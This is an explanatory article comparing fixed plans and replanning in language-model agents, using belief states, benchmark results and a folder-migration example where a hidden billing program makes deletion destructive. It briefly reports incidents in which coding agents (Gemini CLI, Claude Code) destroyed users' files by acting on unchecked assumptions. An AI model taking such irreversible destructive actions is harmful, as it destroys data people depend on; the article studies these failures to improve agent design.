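# Fixed plans versus replanning in language-model agents when facts are hidden and actions cannot be undone

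## How language-model agents plan, act and observe

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and a surrounding program carries them out. Companies use such agents to write software, operate websites and look after servers. Planning means working out several actions before taking them. Researchers disagree about how far ahead an agent should plan and how often it should stop to look at the results. The answer depends a good deal on whether the agent can see the relevant facts and undo its mistakes.

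### The loop of model, tools and environment

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The program builds a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a tool call, which is a request to run a particular command, or a message for the user, which ends the cycle. After a tool call, the program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The environment is whatever the tools can read or change, such as files, databases and web pages, and an observation is the text that a tool returns.

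In this loop, a plan is just more text in the prompt, and Codex includes a tool that lets the model rewrite its task list partway through. The prompt also has a maximum length, so in long sessions the program must replace the transcript with a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to a competing coding agent, warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may get lost this way. Something the agent observed can therefore be missing from the prompt by the time the agent needs it.

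### One task, one missing fact

Suppose a hosting company wants an agent to move a customer's four folders (contracts, invoices, photos and exports) to a new server and delete the old copies. The agent can list, copy and delete folders, and check which programs have a file open in a folder. It can also redirect a folder's address so that programs writing to the old location write to the new one. The old server has no backup. Nobody has told the agent that the customer's billing program still writes payment records to the exports folder every few minutes and reads them at night to prepare the bills.

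*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) defines a planning problem as a tuple ⟨S, A, T, s₀, g⟩. S is the set of possible world states, A is the set of actions, and T is the transition function, which gives the state that follows when the agent takes an action in a state. s₀ is the starting state, and g is the condition that a goal state must meet. In the file task, each of the four folders is present or absent on each of two servers, which gives 4⁴ = 256 arrangements. Three more yes-or-no facts (whether a program still uses exports, whether its address points to the new server, and whether any record is missing) bring the total to 2,048 states. The goal is to have all four folders on the new server, none on the old one, and no record missing.

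*A Concise Introduction to Models and Methods for Automated Planning* (Geffner and Bonet, 2013) defines a plan as a sequence of applicable actions that leads from the initial state to a goal state. If the exports folder is idle, a plan of eight actions, four folder copies and four folder deletions, reaches the goal. If the billing program is running, the same eight actions finish without an error message, but every record written between the copy and the deletion is lost. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) calls a plan executable if each action is applicable when its turn comes, and valid only if it also ends in the goal. The eight actions are executable in both cases but valid only if the folder is idle.

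The state with the missing records is a dead end, meaning the agent can no longer reach the goal, whatever it does. Geffner and Bonet's example is a game in which an agent searches a dark grid for gold. If the agent steps into a pit, it dies and can take no further action.

### Acting with and without looking

Running the eight steps as written is open-loop control, in which the agent's action at each step depends only on the step number. Under closed-loop control, the next action depends on the actions and observations so far. LaValle (2020) explains in *A Plan and Its Execution* that a sequence of actions is enough when their effects are completely predictable, but otherwise a plan has to map states to actions.

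Open-loop control can still be safe. Planning researchers call a fixed sequence "conformant" if it reaches the goal from every initial state the agent considers possible. In the file task, one such plan is to change the address exports are sent to, copy everything, then delete the folder. This takes one extra action and works whether or not anything uses the folder. But an agent that has implicitly assumed the folder is idle has no reason to look for this plan.

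What happens to the customer's records depends on which kind of agent gets the job.

With **a fixed plan**, the agent writes the eight steps and carries them out without revision. It deletes Exports, along with the latest records. If the new server runs out of space while the agent is copying photos, it might also delete photos it hasn't copied, because "delete photos" is still a later step in the plan. The AI Incident Database describes a failure of this type in Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent. The tool allegedly carried on as if a directory existed, and its move operations overwrote all but one file.

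**A step-by-step agent.** The standard design comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which lets the model produce "thoughts" as well as actions. A thought is written reasoning that doesn't change the environment or return an observation. It only adds to the text the model uses to make its next choice. The agent alternates thoughts, actions and observations. On the file task, it might list the exports, notice a file that is two minutes old, write a thought that something is still using the folder, and check before deleting.

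The loop lets the agent check the state but doesn't make it do so. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues ran three step-by-step designs on tasks where an inapplicable action ended the episode, and told the agents to query the state when unsure. The agents did so before only 7.3% of their actions, which shows that a closed-loop design can run nearly open-loop in practice. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and their smaller versions, which are old and were not trained for long reasoning, so the figure may not carry over to current agents.

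*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) adds a review after each attempt at a task. An actor (often a ReAct agent) tries the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and another model call turns the score and the transcript into a written lesson. The lesson goes into a memory, usually of one to three entries, which the actor reads on the next attempt. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, agents with this memory completed 130 of 134 tasks over a series of trials, but the experimenters reset the environment between trials.

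The reflective agent deletes exports, learns of the failure the next morning and records a sensible lesson, that it should look for running programs before deleting a folder. The lesson helps the next customer, but nobody can reset the old server. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues faced the same problem when they included Reflexion in their tests. Because a deployed agent cannot retry after an unsafe act, they had Reflexion write its lessons within a single episode, after malformed tool calls.

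**An agent that replans after failure** guesses the unknown facts and writes a complete plan to reach the goal. If the environment rejects an action, it writes a new plan from the current situation. This works well when the copy of photos fails for lack of space, because the agent stops, frees some space or asks for more, and continues from there. But it doesn't replan after deleting Exports, because the deletion succeeds and only a rejected action triggers a new plan.

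### Hidden facts and belief states

The file task is partially observable, meaning that the agent's observations do not reveal every fact that determines what its actions will do. The usual formal model for such tasks is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought this model from operations research into artificial intelligence. In a POMDP, transitions are probabilistic, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a turns state s into s′. Rewards replace the goal, and the model adds a set of possible observations and a function O(s′, a, o), which is the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′.

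Since the agent cannot read off the true state, it keeps a belief state b, a probability for each state it might be in. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s', a, o)\,\sum_{s} T(s, a, s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

The sum is the predicted probability of each state after the action. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

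Suppose one folder in five is in use during such moves, so the agent starts with a belief of 0.20 that exports is in use. It checks which programs have a file open there. The billing program opens its file only while writing, so suppose the check catches it 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the check finds no open files, the belief falls to (0.20 × 0.4) / (0.20 × 0.4 + 0.80) = 0.09. A second, independent check that also finds none lowers it to 0.04.

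Such a check is a sensing action, which gains information and leaves the world unchanged. The POMDP model has no separate category for sensing actions, and Kaelbling and colleagues point out that in general every action both changes the world and provides information to some degree. For example, copying exports twice and finding more files the second time would also reveal the billing program.

An agent that keeps only the most likely state, without its probability, has no reason to check before acting. In the example, that state is "idle" at 0.20, at 0.09 and at 0.04, so the agent would delete the folder immediately. Kaelbling and colleagues argue more generally that an agent must take its own uncertainty into account to act well, because this lets it recognize when to stop and ask for directions.

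The belief never reaches zero, however many checks come back empty. This matters under the stricter version of the model in *Rollout Heuristics for Online Stochastic Contingent Planning* (2023), where execution ends only once the belief assigns probability 1 to the goal states. Checking alone can never make the agent sure of a deletion, but redirecting the address can, because the unknown fact then no longer affects the outcome.

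A correctly computed belief state also contains everything in the history that is relevant to the next decision, which makes it a sufficient statistic. A language-model agent's transcript may lose some of that information once the program starts summarising it. Designers also cannot rely on the theory to compute the best behaviour. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), which proposes adding explicit beliefs to language models, reports that finding an exact solution is PSPACE-hard over a limited number of steps (so almost certainly impractical for large problems) and undecidable over an unlimited number. The approximate solvers it reviews need a model or simulator of the environment, which an agent on a stranger's server does not usually have.

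### Three ways for the assumption to fail

The eight-step plan assumes that exports is idle. Three separate features of the task make this assumption harmful, and each makes a different remedy fail.

When a fact is hidden, looking helps if the agent looks in the right place before it deletes anything. Claude Code missed that place in September 2026, according to a developer's account relayed in InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). It was clearing out a test copy of a project that contained 614 Windows folders, which were really pointers to the developer's live files. The agent followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 working files in under two minutes. Ten earlier jobs in the same series had gone without trouble.

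Checking after every step does not reveal effects that appear later. Suppose the agent deletes the folder of records that the billing program reads at night. A check right after the deletion shows an empty folder and a successful command, just as it would if the deletion were harmless.

Actions differ in how far they can be reversed. An agent that deletes records may later reach the right diagnosis and make a new plan, but the records will still be gone. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it so that the user can undo the edit, but it cannot do the same for actions on remote databases and deployments.

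### Decomposition is not commitment

Decomposition and commitment are separate design choices, though people often confuse them. Decomposition means splitting a task into subtasks. Commitment is how far ahead an agent fixes its actions before observing again, and how many unobserved facts those actions depend on.

*Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent can break a task into steps without committing to all of them in advance. In its plan-and-execute design, a planner model breaks the user's request into steps, and an executor model turns each step into clicks and keystrokes on a web page. Asked to follow the top contributor of a GitHub project, the planner writes two steps, one to open the contributors page and one to identify and follow the person at the top. In the basic version the plan then stays fixed, and the executor may keep following it even after a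 search returns nothing. In the fuller version the planner still breaks the task into steps, but it writes a new plan after every executor step, so the agent commits to only one step at a time. Once the contributors page is open, the new plan can name the top contributor.

The length of an agent's plan is easy to confuse with its commitment to that plan. Huang and colleagues sort designs by commitment, with ReAct and Reflexion at the conservative end, where the agent relies only on what it has observed, and Plan-and-Act at the aggressive end, where it assumes the missing facts and plans through to the goal. That description fits the length of Plan-and-Act's plans, but it fits the fuller version less well, because an agent that rewrites its plan after each step is only ever committed to the next one. In the file task, an agent can therefore plan to "copy, check, redirect, delete" at the outset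 and still wait for the result of the check before deciding whether to delete exports.

### The three positions

The case for a fixed plan is that an agent that thinks through the whole task before acting keeps its steps consistent and uses fewer model calls. The case for acting step by step is that any step planned ahead rests on guesses, which the next observation could replace with facts. A third position is that an agent should keep its plan until the benefits of a new one outweigh the drawbacks of replanning. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) train a model to make this decision at each step. The drawbacks they consider include the erratic behaviour that too much replanning can cause.

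Advocates of fixed plans and advocates of replanning disagree first about how much an agent can find out before it has to act, and about whether a wrong assumption will produce a visible error while there is still time to respond. They also differ in how they weigh the effort of a check against the harm it could prevent. An extra check of exports takes a second or so and one more model call, which looks wasteful if efficiency is measured by counting calls but is very little compared with losing a day of payment records.

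## The case for committing to a plan before acting

When subtasks compete for the same space and tools, an agent can reconcile them only by considering them together. Suppose an agent has to move four folders to a new server, deleting each original once it is copied. If it plans the whole move first, it can add up the folder sizes and see whether they fit. An agent that plans one step at a time may not discover a lack of space until the third folder, after it has deleted the originals of the first two.

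An ordinary program can also carry out a finished plan without calling the model after every step, and it can run two steps at the same time if neither needs the other's result. Someone can review the whole plan before it runs. A reviewer who knows about the billing program would see "delete exports" in it and object before any record was at risk.

### From ReWOO to Plan-and-Act

*ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) splits an agent into a planner, a worker and a solver. The planner is a single model call that writes every step in advance and names a tool for each. If a step needs an earlier result, the planner writes a placeholder such as #E1. The worker runs the tools and fills in the placeholders. The solver, another model call, reads the plan with the collected evidence and writes the answer. For example, to find out which of two politicians is older, the planner can write two searches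 and a comparison of their results, #E1 and #E2, before either search runs.

The saving comes from sending less text to the model. A step-by-step agent resends its instructions, its worked examples and its growing history at every step. If the fixed part of the prompt has P tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) and each step adds h tokens, then k steps take

$$kP + \frac{k(k-1)}{2}\,h$$

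input tokens. ReWOO needs at most about 2P + kh, because the model reads the evidence only once, at the end. With P = 1,000, h = 300 and ten steps, that is 23,500 tokens against 5,000. Caching, in which the provider stores the model's work on text it has already read, now makes much of this repetition cheaper. In a robot-control test, Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Embo-Harness*, measured a cache hit rate above 95% for an agent that kept its full history.

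On six public question-answering benchmarks with GPT-3.5, ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens than ReAct and was 4.4 percentage points more accurate. The accuracy gain surprised Xu and colleagues, who read 100 failures of each system to explain it. ReAct's reasoning went wrong in 76 of its failures, compared with 51 for ReWOO. After a failed search, ReAct often alternated between two tools until it ran out of room in the prompt. ReWOO never ran out of room, but its searches more often failed to find what the plan required (29 failures, compared with 20 for ReAct).

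Almost every tool in these tests was a search or a calculation, so a useless step wasted tokens but changed nothing in the world. Xu and colleagues also concede that planning without observations becomes impractical when the agent knows little about its surroundings. For example, if the task is to put a vase in a safe and the room is full of drawers and shelves, the planner has to list every place the vase might be.

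Kim, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling*, had the planner also record which steps depend on which. If the question is how much Microsoft's market value must grow to exceed Apple's, the planner lists two searches and a calculation that needs both results. A scheduling program starts the searches together and runs the calculation once both have finished. This system, LLMCompiler, ran up to 3.7 times faster than ReAct and cost up to 6.7 times less on a film-recommendation task in which every search was independent. On questions with more complicated dependencies, it ran at most 2.3 times faster and cost at most 4.7 times less.

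Parallel work does not require a plan for the whole task, though. Kim and colleagues mention that OpenAI had just added a feature that lets a model request several tool calls in one turn. A step-by-step agent can use it to run both searches at once and then decide what to do next.

Plan-and-Act, a 2025 paper from an overlapping team, applied the design to websites. Its executor receives the planner's list of steps and the code of the current web page, then returns one action. The browser performs the action and shows a new page, the executor discards page code it no longer needs, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. In the version with a fixed plan, the planner writes its steps without seeing most of the pages they refer to.

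A usable plan is hard to write. Erdogan and colleagues tested a system in which a planner writes a plan and an executor carries it out. The 165 test tasks ran on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a map service. Their best-trained executor solved 37.0% of the tasks without a planner and 23.6% with an untrained one. They attributed the drop to plans that did not fit the sites and confused the executor.

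To train the planner, the researchers had another model infer the plan behind each successful session from its records, then generated 15,000 more similar examples. With a fixed plan from this planner, the executor solved 43.6% of the tasks, eleven more tasks than with no plan. It did well at jobs like sorting a table or posting a comment, but badly when the right step depended on what a page contained. When the planner wrote a new plan after every action, the executor solved 53.9%, although that planner had also been trained on examples of replanning. A good plan therefore helped, but the results don't show any benefit from keeping it fixed.

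Some designers still keep the plan fixed on purpose. In the robot experiments of *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026), a vision-language model writes the complete list of subgoals at the start, and later observations determine only when the robot moves to the next one. This lets the experimenters give every version of the robot's controller the same instructions.

### A test against formal semantics

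In October 2026, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared making a whole plan with acting step by step on the same tasks. They wrote each task in PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems, but showed the models only a plain-English description. They used the PDDL version to determine whether each action was applicable and whether the goal had been reached.

The 50 tasks came from five domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls with a two-handed robot, delivering packages by truck and plane, assigning web traffic to servers, and placing patients in hospital beds. Forty tasks had a solution, and their shortest solutions ranged from 2 to 63 actions.

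In the offline setting, the model read the description and returned a complete plan, which a validator checked once. In the online setting, an agent used tools to read the task, query the current state or carry out one action at a time. An inapplicable action ended an online episode and made an offline plan invalid. The agent could make up to 20 tool calls, or three times the length of the shortest solution if that was greater.

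Each of the four models ran every task under six offline prompting strategies, for a total of 1,200 episodes. The simplest was direct prompting, in which the model wrote the plan in a single call. With chain-of-thought, the model reasoned freely first. With Plan-and-Solve it first sketched subgoals, and with Step-Back it first listed constraints. With Self-Refine it alternated between drafting and critiquing, and with Tree of Thoughts it searched over partial plans. The other 600 episodes were online and used ReAct, Reflexion, and a version of ReAct in which a second call to the same model had to approve each action.

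The table shows the share of the 40 solvable tasks that each model solved. Of the three online designs, it includes only ReAct, because neither of the others beat it for any model.

| Model | Offline, direct prompting | Offline, best strategy | Online, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% (chain-of-thought) | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 65.0% (Plan-and-Solve) | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 25.0% (direct) | 12.5% |
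| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 27.5% (chain-of-thought) | 7.5% |

The headline gap of 77.5% to 40% compares the best of six strategies with the best of three, and more than half of it disappears if GPT-4o has to answer directly. Even so, direct prompting beat ReAct for all four models and used far fewer tokens, about 1,500 per episode compared with 25,600. The choice of prompting strategy matters less than it appears from the table, because none of the differences between strategies remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and each configuration ran only once.

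Inapplicable actions caused most of the failures in both offline and online planning. They invalidated 46% to 64% of offline plans for solvable tasks, depending on the strategy, and ended about two thirds of online episodes. Online episodes averaged 5.8 actions but only 0.5 state queries, and just 7.3% of actions followed a query.

### Why acting online should not lower the score

An online agent has every option an offline planner has, and some more. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues turn this into a proof by describing an agent that copies any offline planner:

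1. The agent makes four calls, for the task overview, the list of objects, the catalogue of actions and the current state. Together these contain everything the offline planner gets to read.
2. It runs the offline planner internally on that information and obtains a complete plan.
3. It carries out the steps in order and submits the result.

Since the world is deterministic, each action leads to the same state as it did in the validator, so a plan that is valid offline also succeeds online. The agent needs four calls, plus one per step and one to submit. For a task whose shortest solution has ten actions, that is 15 calls out of a budget of 30. Every successful offline plan in the study fitted within the budget.

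The online shortfall must therefore come from how the agent's program presents the task to the model, what the agent looks up, or when it commits to an action, rather than from the environment. A lack of state queries alone does not explain it, because offline planners make none and still did better. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think overconfidence is the more likely cause. The agents committed to one action at a time before they had a complete plan, relying on beliefs about the state that they rarely checked.

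The proof supports thinking the whole task through first more strongly than it supports a fixed plan. The agent in the proof still receives a response after every action and can change course if a response is unexpected. The proof also shows only that a matching agent exists. A model that has to produce one thought and one action per turn may never write out the plan first.

The copying argument still holds when facts are hidden, provided the environment doesn't change while the agent reads and plans. But matching the offline planner is then a weak standard. If the description of the file task leaves out the billing program, the planner and its copy will both delete exports, and an agent that checks before deleting can do better.

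### When good steps make a bad route

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that the trouble with acting step by step is built into the method. They model a step-by-step agent as one that gives each action a score û(s, a), judged from the current state s alone, and takes the action with the highest score:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a}\, \hat{u}(s,a)$$

An agent that chooses each action without looking ahead can do arbitrarily badly. If it prefers action a to action b in some state, we can construct a world where a leads to nothing of value and b leads, one step later, to a reward of any size we choose. The agent takes a and gets nothing. Beam search, which keeps several promising routes open at once, fails in the same way when a world has so many attractive first steps that the search drops the right one. Looking just one step ahead is enough to find the best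 route in some worlds where every agent that doesn't look ahead gets nothing.

In the file task, redirecting the exports address would score low under this kind of local judgment, because it neither moves nor removes a file. The redirect becomes valuable only later, when the agent deletes the folder.

The proof takes the agent's scores as given and then constructs a world where following them fails, so it does not cover an agent whose scores already reflect later consequences. This limit matters for current models because a model trained for long reasoning may work through those consequences within a single thought. The same construction also works against an agent with limited lookahead, if the reward lies one step beyond what the agent considers.

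In the experiments, models answered questions by following links through a network of facts. Some first steps were traps that looked good but led away from the answer. Agents choosing one step at a time took the trap in 55.6% of cases and recovered from their first error in only 5.4%. All the methods performed equally well when the experimenters forced a correct first step, and all of them failed when the experimenters forced the trap.

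Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called FLARE. Before each action, the model suggests candidates, simulates sequences of actions three steps deep by default, and evaluates each sequence as a whole. FLARE rates each first action by the sequences that begin with it, takes the best one, and repeats the process from the new state. It cut the rate of falling into traps to 17.8% and raised the recovery rate to 29.7%.

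On ALFWorld's household tasks, plain ReAct succeeded 61.3% of the time. Adding a tree search that committed to the full sequence of actions it found raised the success rate to 73.5%. Using FLARE instead, which commits only to the next action, raised it to 77.8%. Most of the gain came from looking ahead, and the method that committed to less did better. Wang and colleagues call committing to an entire sequence brittle because an early misjudgment affects everything after it.

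FLARE needs a way to simulate what actions will do. *MCP-Cosmos* (Ganapavarapu and Patel, 2026) used language models to predict what each tool would return. Its agent built a complete plan from these predictions and ran it without revision on 24 tasks, each involving two or three outside services. Every tool call in the planned runs succeeded, compared with 77.7% of ReAct's calls. But a successful call can still fetch the wrong thing, and a language-model judge gave the planned runs between 31.4% and 38.5% for fulfilling the task, compared with 46.8% for ReAct. The planning set-up that used the most tokens needed 302,000 per task, while ReAct needed 49,000.

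### Checking a plan before it runs

Under good conditions, review can catch invalid plans before the agent acts. GPT-4o's best strategy still produced invalid plans for nine of the 40 solvable tasks, and anyone with the October validator could have stopped all nine.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend putting a validator in front of step-by-step agents too, to intercept inapplicable actions one at a time. Checking the whole plan can catch more errors. If an agent tries to delete the old photos before copying them, a validator that checks only whether the server permits each action will allow the deletion. A check of the full plan will find that the photos never reach the new server.

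The models reviewed their own work poorly. Self-Refine, whose critiques covered only names and formatting, never beat direct prompting by more than five points. The online critic had the same history as the agent it supervised and could not query the state. Inapplicable actions ended 66% of its episodes on solvable tasks, compared with 67% for plain ReAct. Another 15% ran out of budget because every rejected proposal used up a call.

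A reviewer is most useful when it has information the planner lacked. A validator would approve the eight-step plan if its model of the server listed exports as idle.

### Newer models and less orderly worlds

The October test suited fixed plans in two ways. Its worlds were deterministic and fully observable, so a correct plan could not go out of date. It also ended an episode at the first inapplicable action, which removed one of the main benefits of feedback. On a real server, a copy that fails for lack of space returns an error message that the agent can respond to. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues acknowledge that reporting such errors instead of ending the episode would have favoured the online agents.

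The October test also used older models, and newer ones are far better at planning alone. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models without tools on 360 new tasks in PDDL. GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the best conventional planning program. One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps. When the experimenters replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on PlanBench, an older and easier set of planning tasks, with or without help from a PDDL-based system.

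These results make a fixed plan much more attractive when the description contains every relevant fact. They do not show whether a step-by-step agent built on the same model would do worse, since it could write the same plan in its first thought.

*Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs on newer models, although its planner also revised its subgoals when the actor finished one or got stuck. In MiniGrid, a set of small grid puzzles, a GPT-5.6 Sol planner directing a GPT-5.6 Terra actor succeeded 38.6% of the time, compared with 31.4% for Terra alone as a ReAct agent. Sol is the stronger model, so the gain may come from Sol's help rather than from planning itself.

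The advantage of a separate planner reversed when the same model filled both roles and the amount of training was matched. In all four game environments, trained Qwen3-VL models of two sizes did worse as a separate planner and actor than as a single ReAct agent. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the larger model scored 50.7% with a separate planner and 60.1% without one.

Li and colleagues' results count against the claim that a separate plan keeps subtasks consistent. They asked a planner and an actor to report the state of the game from the same observation, and the two contradicted each other at least once in 85% of failed runs. When they supplied the true facts, the GPT-5.6 pair's success rate rose from 47.2% to 84.1%.

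The closest to a direct test on a current frontier model comes from robotics. Wu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra control a simulated robot arm on 20 tasks, three times each. In one version, an extra call first divided the task into subtasks, which the model then carried out in order. With this explicit plan, the model succeeded in 61.7% of runs and took 16.5 minutes, compared with 65.0% and 13.9 minutes without it. The difference in success is only two runs out of 60, so the plan probably affected only the time.

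A smaller commitment did help in a later round with sharper camera images, when Wu and colleagues let the model issue several actions at once without looking in between. Success rose from 83.3% to 90.0%, and the time fell from 14.6 minutes to 10.5. The model did this in about 30% of cases, for an average of three actions, typically to approach an object, grasp it and draw back, which are moves whose results it could predict. In the file task, copying contracts, invoices and photos in one go would be a similar sequence, but deleting exports would not.

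## The case for choosing each action after the last observation

An agent knows least about a task at the start, when a fixed plan requires it to decide every step. In the file task, an agent that writes all eight steps in advance decides to delete exports before it has listed the folder. By the time it reaches the deletion, it has read the output of several commands, which may include signs that the folder is in use. An agent that chooses its next action at that point can use this evidence without running more commands, while an agent with a fixed plan ignores it.

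Decision theory supports the argument for an agent that reasons correctly. Let Q(b, a) be the expected value of action a under belief b, and let b_o be the belief after observation o. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_o\big[\max_a Q(b_o, a)\big] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}_o\big[Q(b_o, a)\big]$$

An agent that looks before acting can choose the best action for each observation instead of one action for all of them. Looking cannot lower the expected value, because the agent can still take the action it would have chosen without looking.

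Suppose that deleting an idle exports folder is worth 1, deleting one in use is worth −5, leaving it alone is worth 0, and the agent cannot redirect the address. With the earlier 20% chance that the folder is in use, deleting it without checking is worth 0.80 − 0.20 × 5 = −0.20, so the best fixed choice is to leave it alone. If the agent first runs the check that catches the billing program 60% of the time, and deletes only when the check finds nothing, the value rises to 0.80 − 0.08 × 5 = 0.40. This calculation assumes that running the check carries no penalty and that the agent draws the right conclusion from it, which language-model agents often fail to do.

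### The dispute over reactive and universal plans

Robotics researchers debated this question in the 1980s. Kaelbling (1987), in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, accepted that a robot could follow a plan blindly in a simple, carefully engineered setting, but argued that it has to check that its actions are having their intended effects when the setting is unpredictable. Agre and Chapman went further the same year in *Pengi*. Their program played a video game without an explicit model of the game's world, and they argued that everyday activity depends on improvising from moment to moment.

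A system can also plan ahead without committing to one course of events. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, gave his planner only a goal and had it work out a reaction for each situation the robot might meet. The robot checks its situation after every step and looks up what to do. If a baby knocks over the robot's blocks, the robot finds the new situation in the same plan and continues from there.

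Ginsberg objected in *Universal Planning* (1989) that a universal plan has too many situations to cover. A robot with n yes-or-no sensors can face 2ⁿ situations. Ginsberg counted the possible universal plans and the circuits that can be built from a given number of logic gates, and concluded that a typical universal plan needs on the order of 2ⁿ gates. A table for the file task would need only 2,048 entries, one for each state, but with forty yes-or-no facts it would need more than a trillion.

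The right reaction can also depend on details that nobody would think to list. Ginsberg pointed out that if a baby keeps moving someone's blocks, that person might carry two blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom. He wanted agents to observe and think before acting. He accepted preparing for likely contingencies, provided the agent could replan when something unlikely happened.

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the count applies to arbitrary functions, and real tasks are not arbitrary. The same reasoning would imply that vision is impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Chapman's program Blockhead copied a stack of blocks in a world with 45 blocks and about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, using a control circuit of 152 gates. It tracked a handful of blocks and ignored the rest. To reach a buried block, for instance,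 it moved whatever lay on top to the table without identifying it. But Blockhead's visual system read the blocks' positions directly from the simulator, which left out much of the difficulty of seeing. Chapman also conceded that Pengi could not detect some kinds of new situation.

Ginsberg's count does not apply to a language-model agent, because the model works out its response when a situation comes up and does not need reactions stored in advance. In ReAct, the model writes a thought between observing and acting, which is close to the thinking that Ginsberg wanted at that point.

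In 1994 Nilsson, in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control*, proposed a more compact reactive program. It is an ordered list of conditions, each paired with an action, and the agent always carries out the action next to the first condition that is true. The goal is at the top, and each action normally brings about a condition higher up the list. For the file task the list could be:

1. All four folders are on the new server and none is on the old one: stop.
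2. The exports address is redirected and all four folders are on the new server: delete an old folder.
3. The exports address is redirected: copy a missing folder.
4. Otherwise: redirect the exports address.

If a colleague has already copied photos, the agent skips that step, and if the new copy disappears before the agent deletes the original, the agent makes another. Nilsson thought the main drawback was the extra computation, since the agent keeps checking conditions that are irrelevant or easy to predict. He also wrote that occasional setbacks merely delay the goal, but this is true only while the agent can repeat the failed step. If the exports folder disappears from both servers, an agent following the list will try to copy a folder that no longer exists.

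### The first tests of ReAct

Yao and colleagues claimed in 2022 that reasoning and acting help each other. Thoughts let the agent form, track and adjust a plan, while actions supply facts for the next thought. They tested this on Google's PaLM-540B, with one to six worked examples in each prompt. HotpotQA contains questions that require two or more Wikipedia passages, Fever requires the model to judge whether a claim is true, and WebShop is a simulated online shop. The table gives the percentage of correct answers or completed tasks. The ALFWorld figures are for the best prompt of each kind.

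| Test | Reasoning only | Acting only | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 29.4 | 25.7 | 27.4 |
| Fever | 56.3 | 58.9 | 60.9 |
| ALFWorld | not tested | 45 | 71 |
| WebShop | not tested | 30.1 | 40.0 |

Only the two Wikipedia tests compare ReAct, which looks things up, with a model that only reasons. Looking things up helped on Fever and hurt slightly on HotpotQA. Yao and colleagues read 200 of the HotpotQA answers to find out why. Invented facts and reasoning accounted for 56% of the reasoning-only model's failures and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors, which included repeating the same thoughts and actions in a loop, accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% of the reasoning-only model's. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful.

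On ALFWorld and WebShop, both agents saw the result of every action, and only ReAct wrote thoughts. The large gains are therefore evidence for thinking during the task. These gains don't show whether a step-by-step agent does better than one with a fixed plan, because Yao and colleagues did not test a fixed plan. They did test a version of ReAct whose thoughts only described what the agent saw and what remained to be done. Its best score on ALFWorld was 53%, so feedback without broader reasoning accounted for only part of the result.

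### Did the worked examples do the work?

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) argues that ReAct's success came mostly from its worked examples. In the original ALFWorld tests, both examples in the prompt showed the same type of chore as the test task. For example, an agent asked to heat an egg had just read two transcripts about heating food. Verma and colleagues varied only the examples and measured the percentage of tasks that four models completed.

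| Worked examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Thoughts replaced with filler | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| One example of a different chore | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60.0 |
| Both examples of a different chore | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 6.6 |

The last row is the most damaging because the chores share most of their actions, so an agent that understood the examples should have been able to adapt them. GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to put away one object and the task was to put away two. When Verma and colleagues replaced the names of objects and places in the examples with synonyms, GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate fell from 27.6% to 1.6%, although the other three models changed much less.

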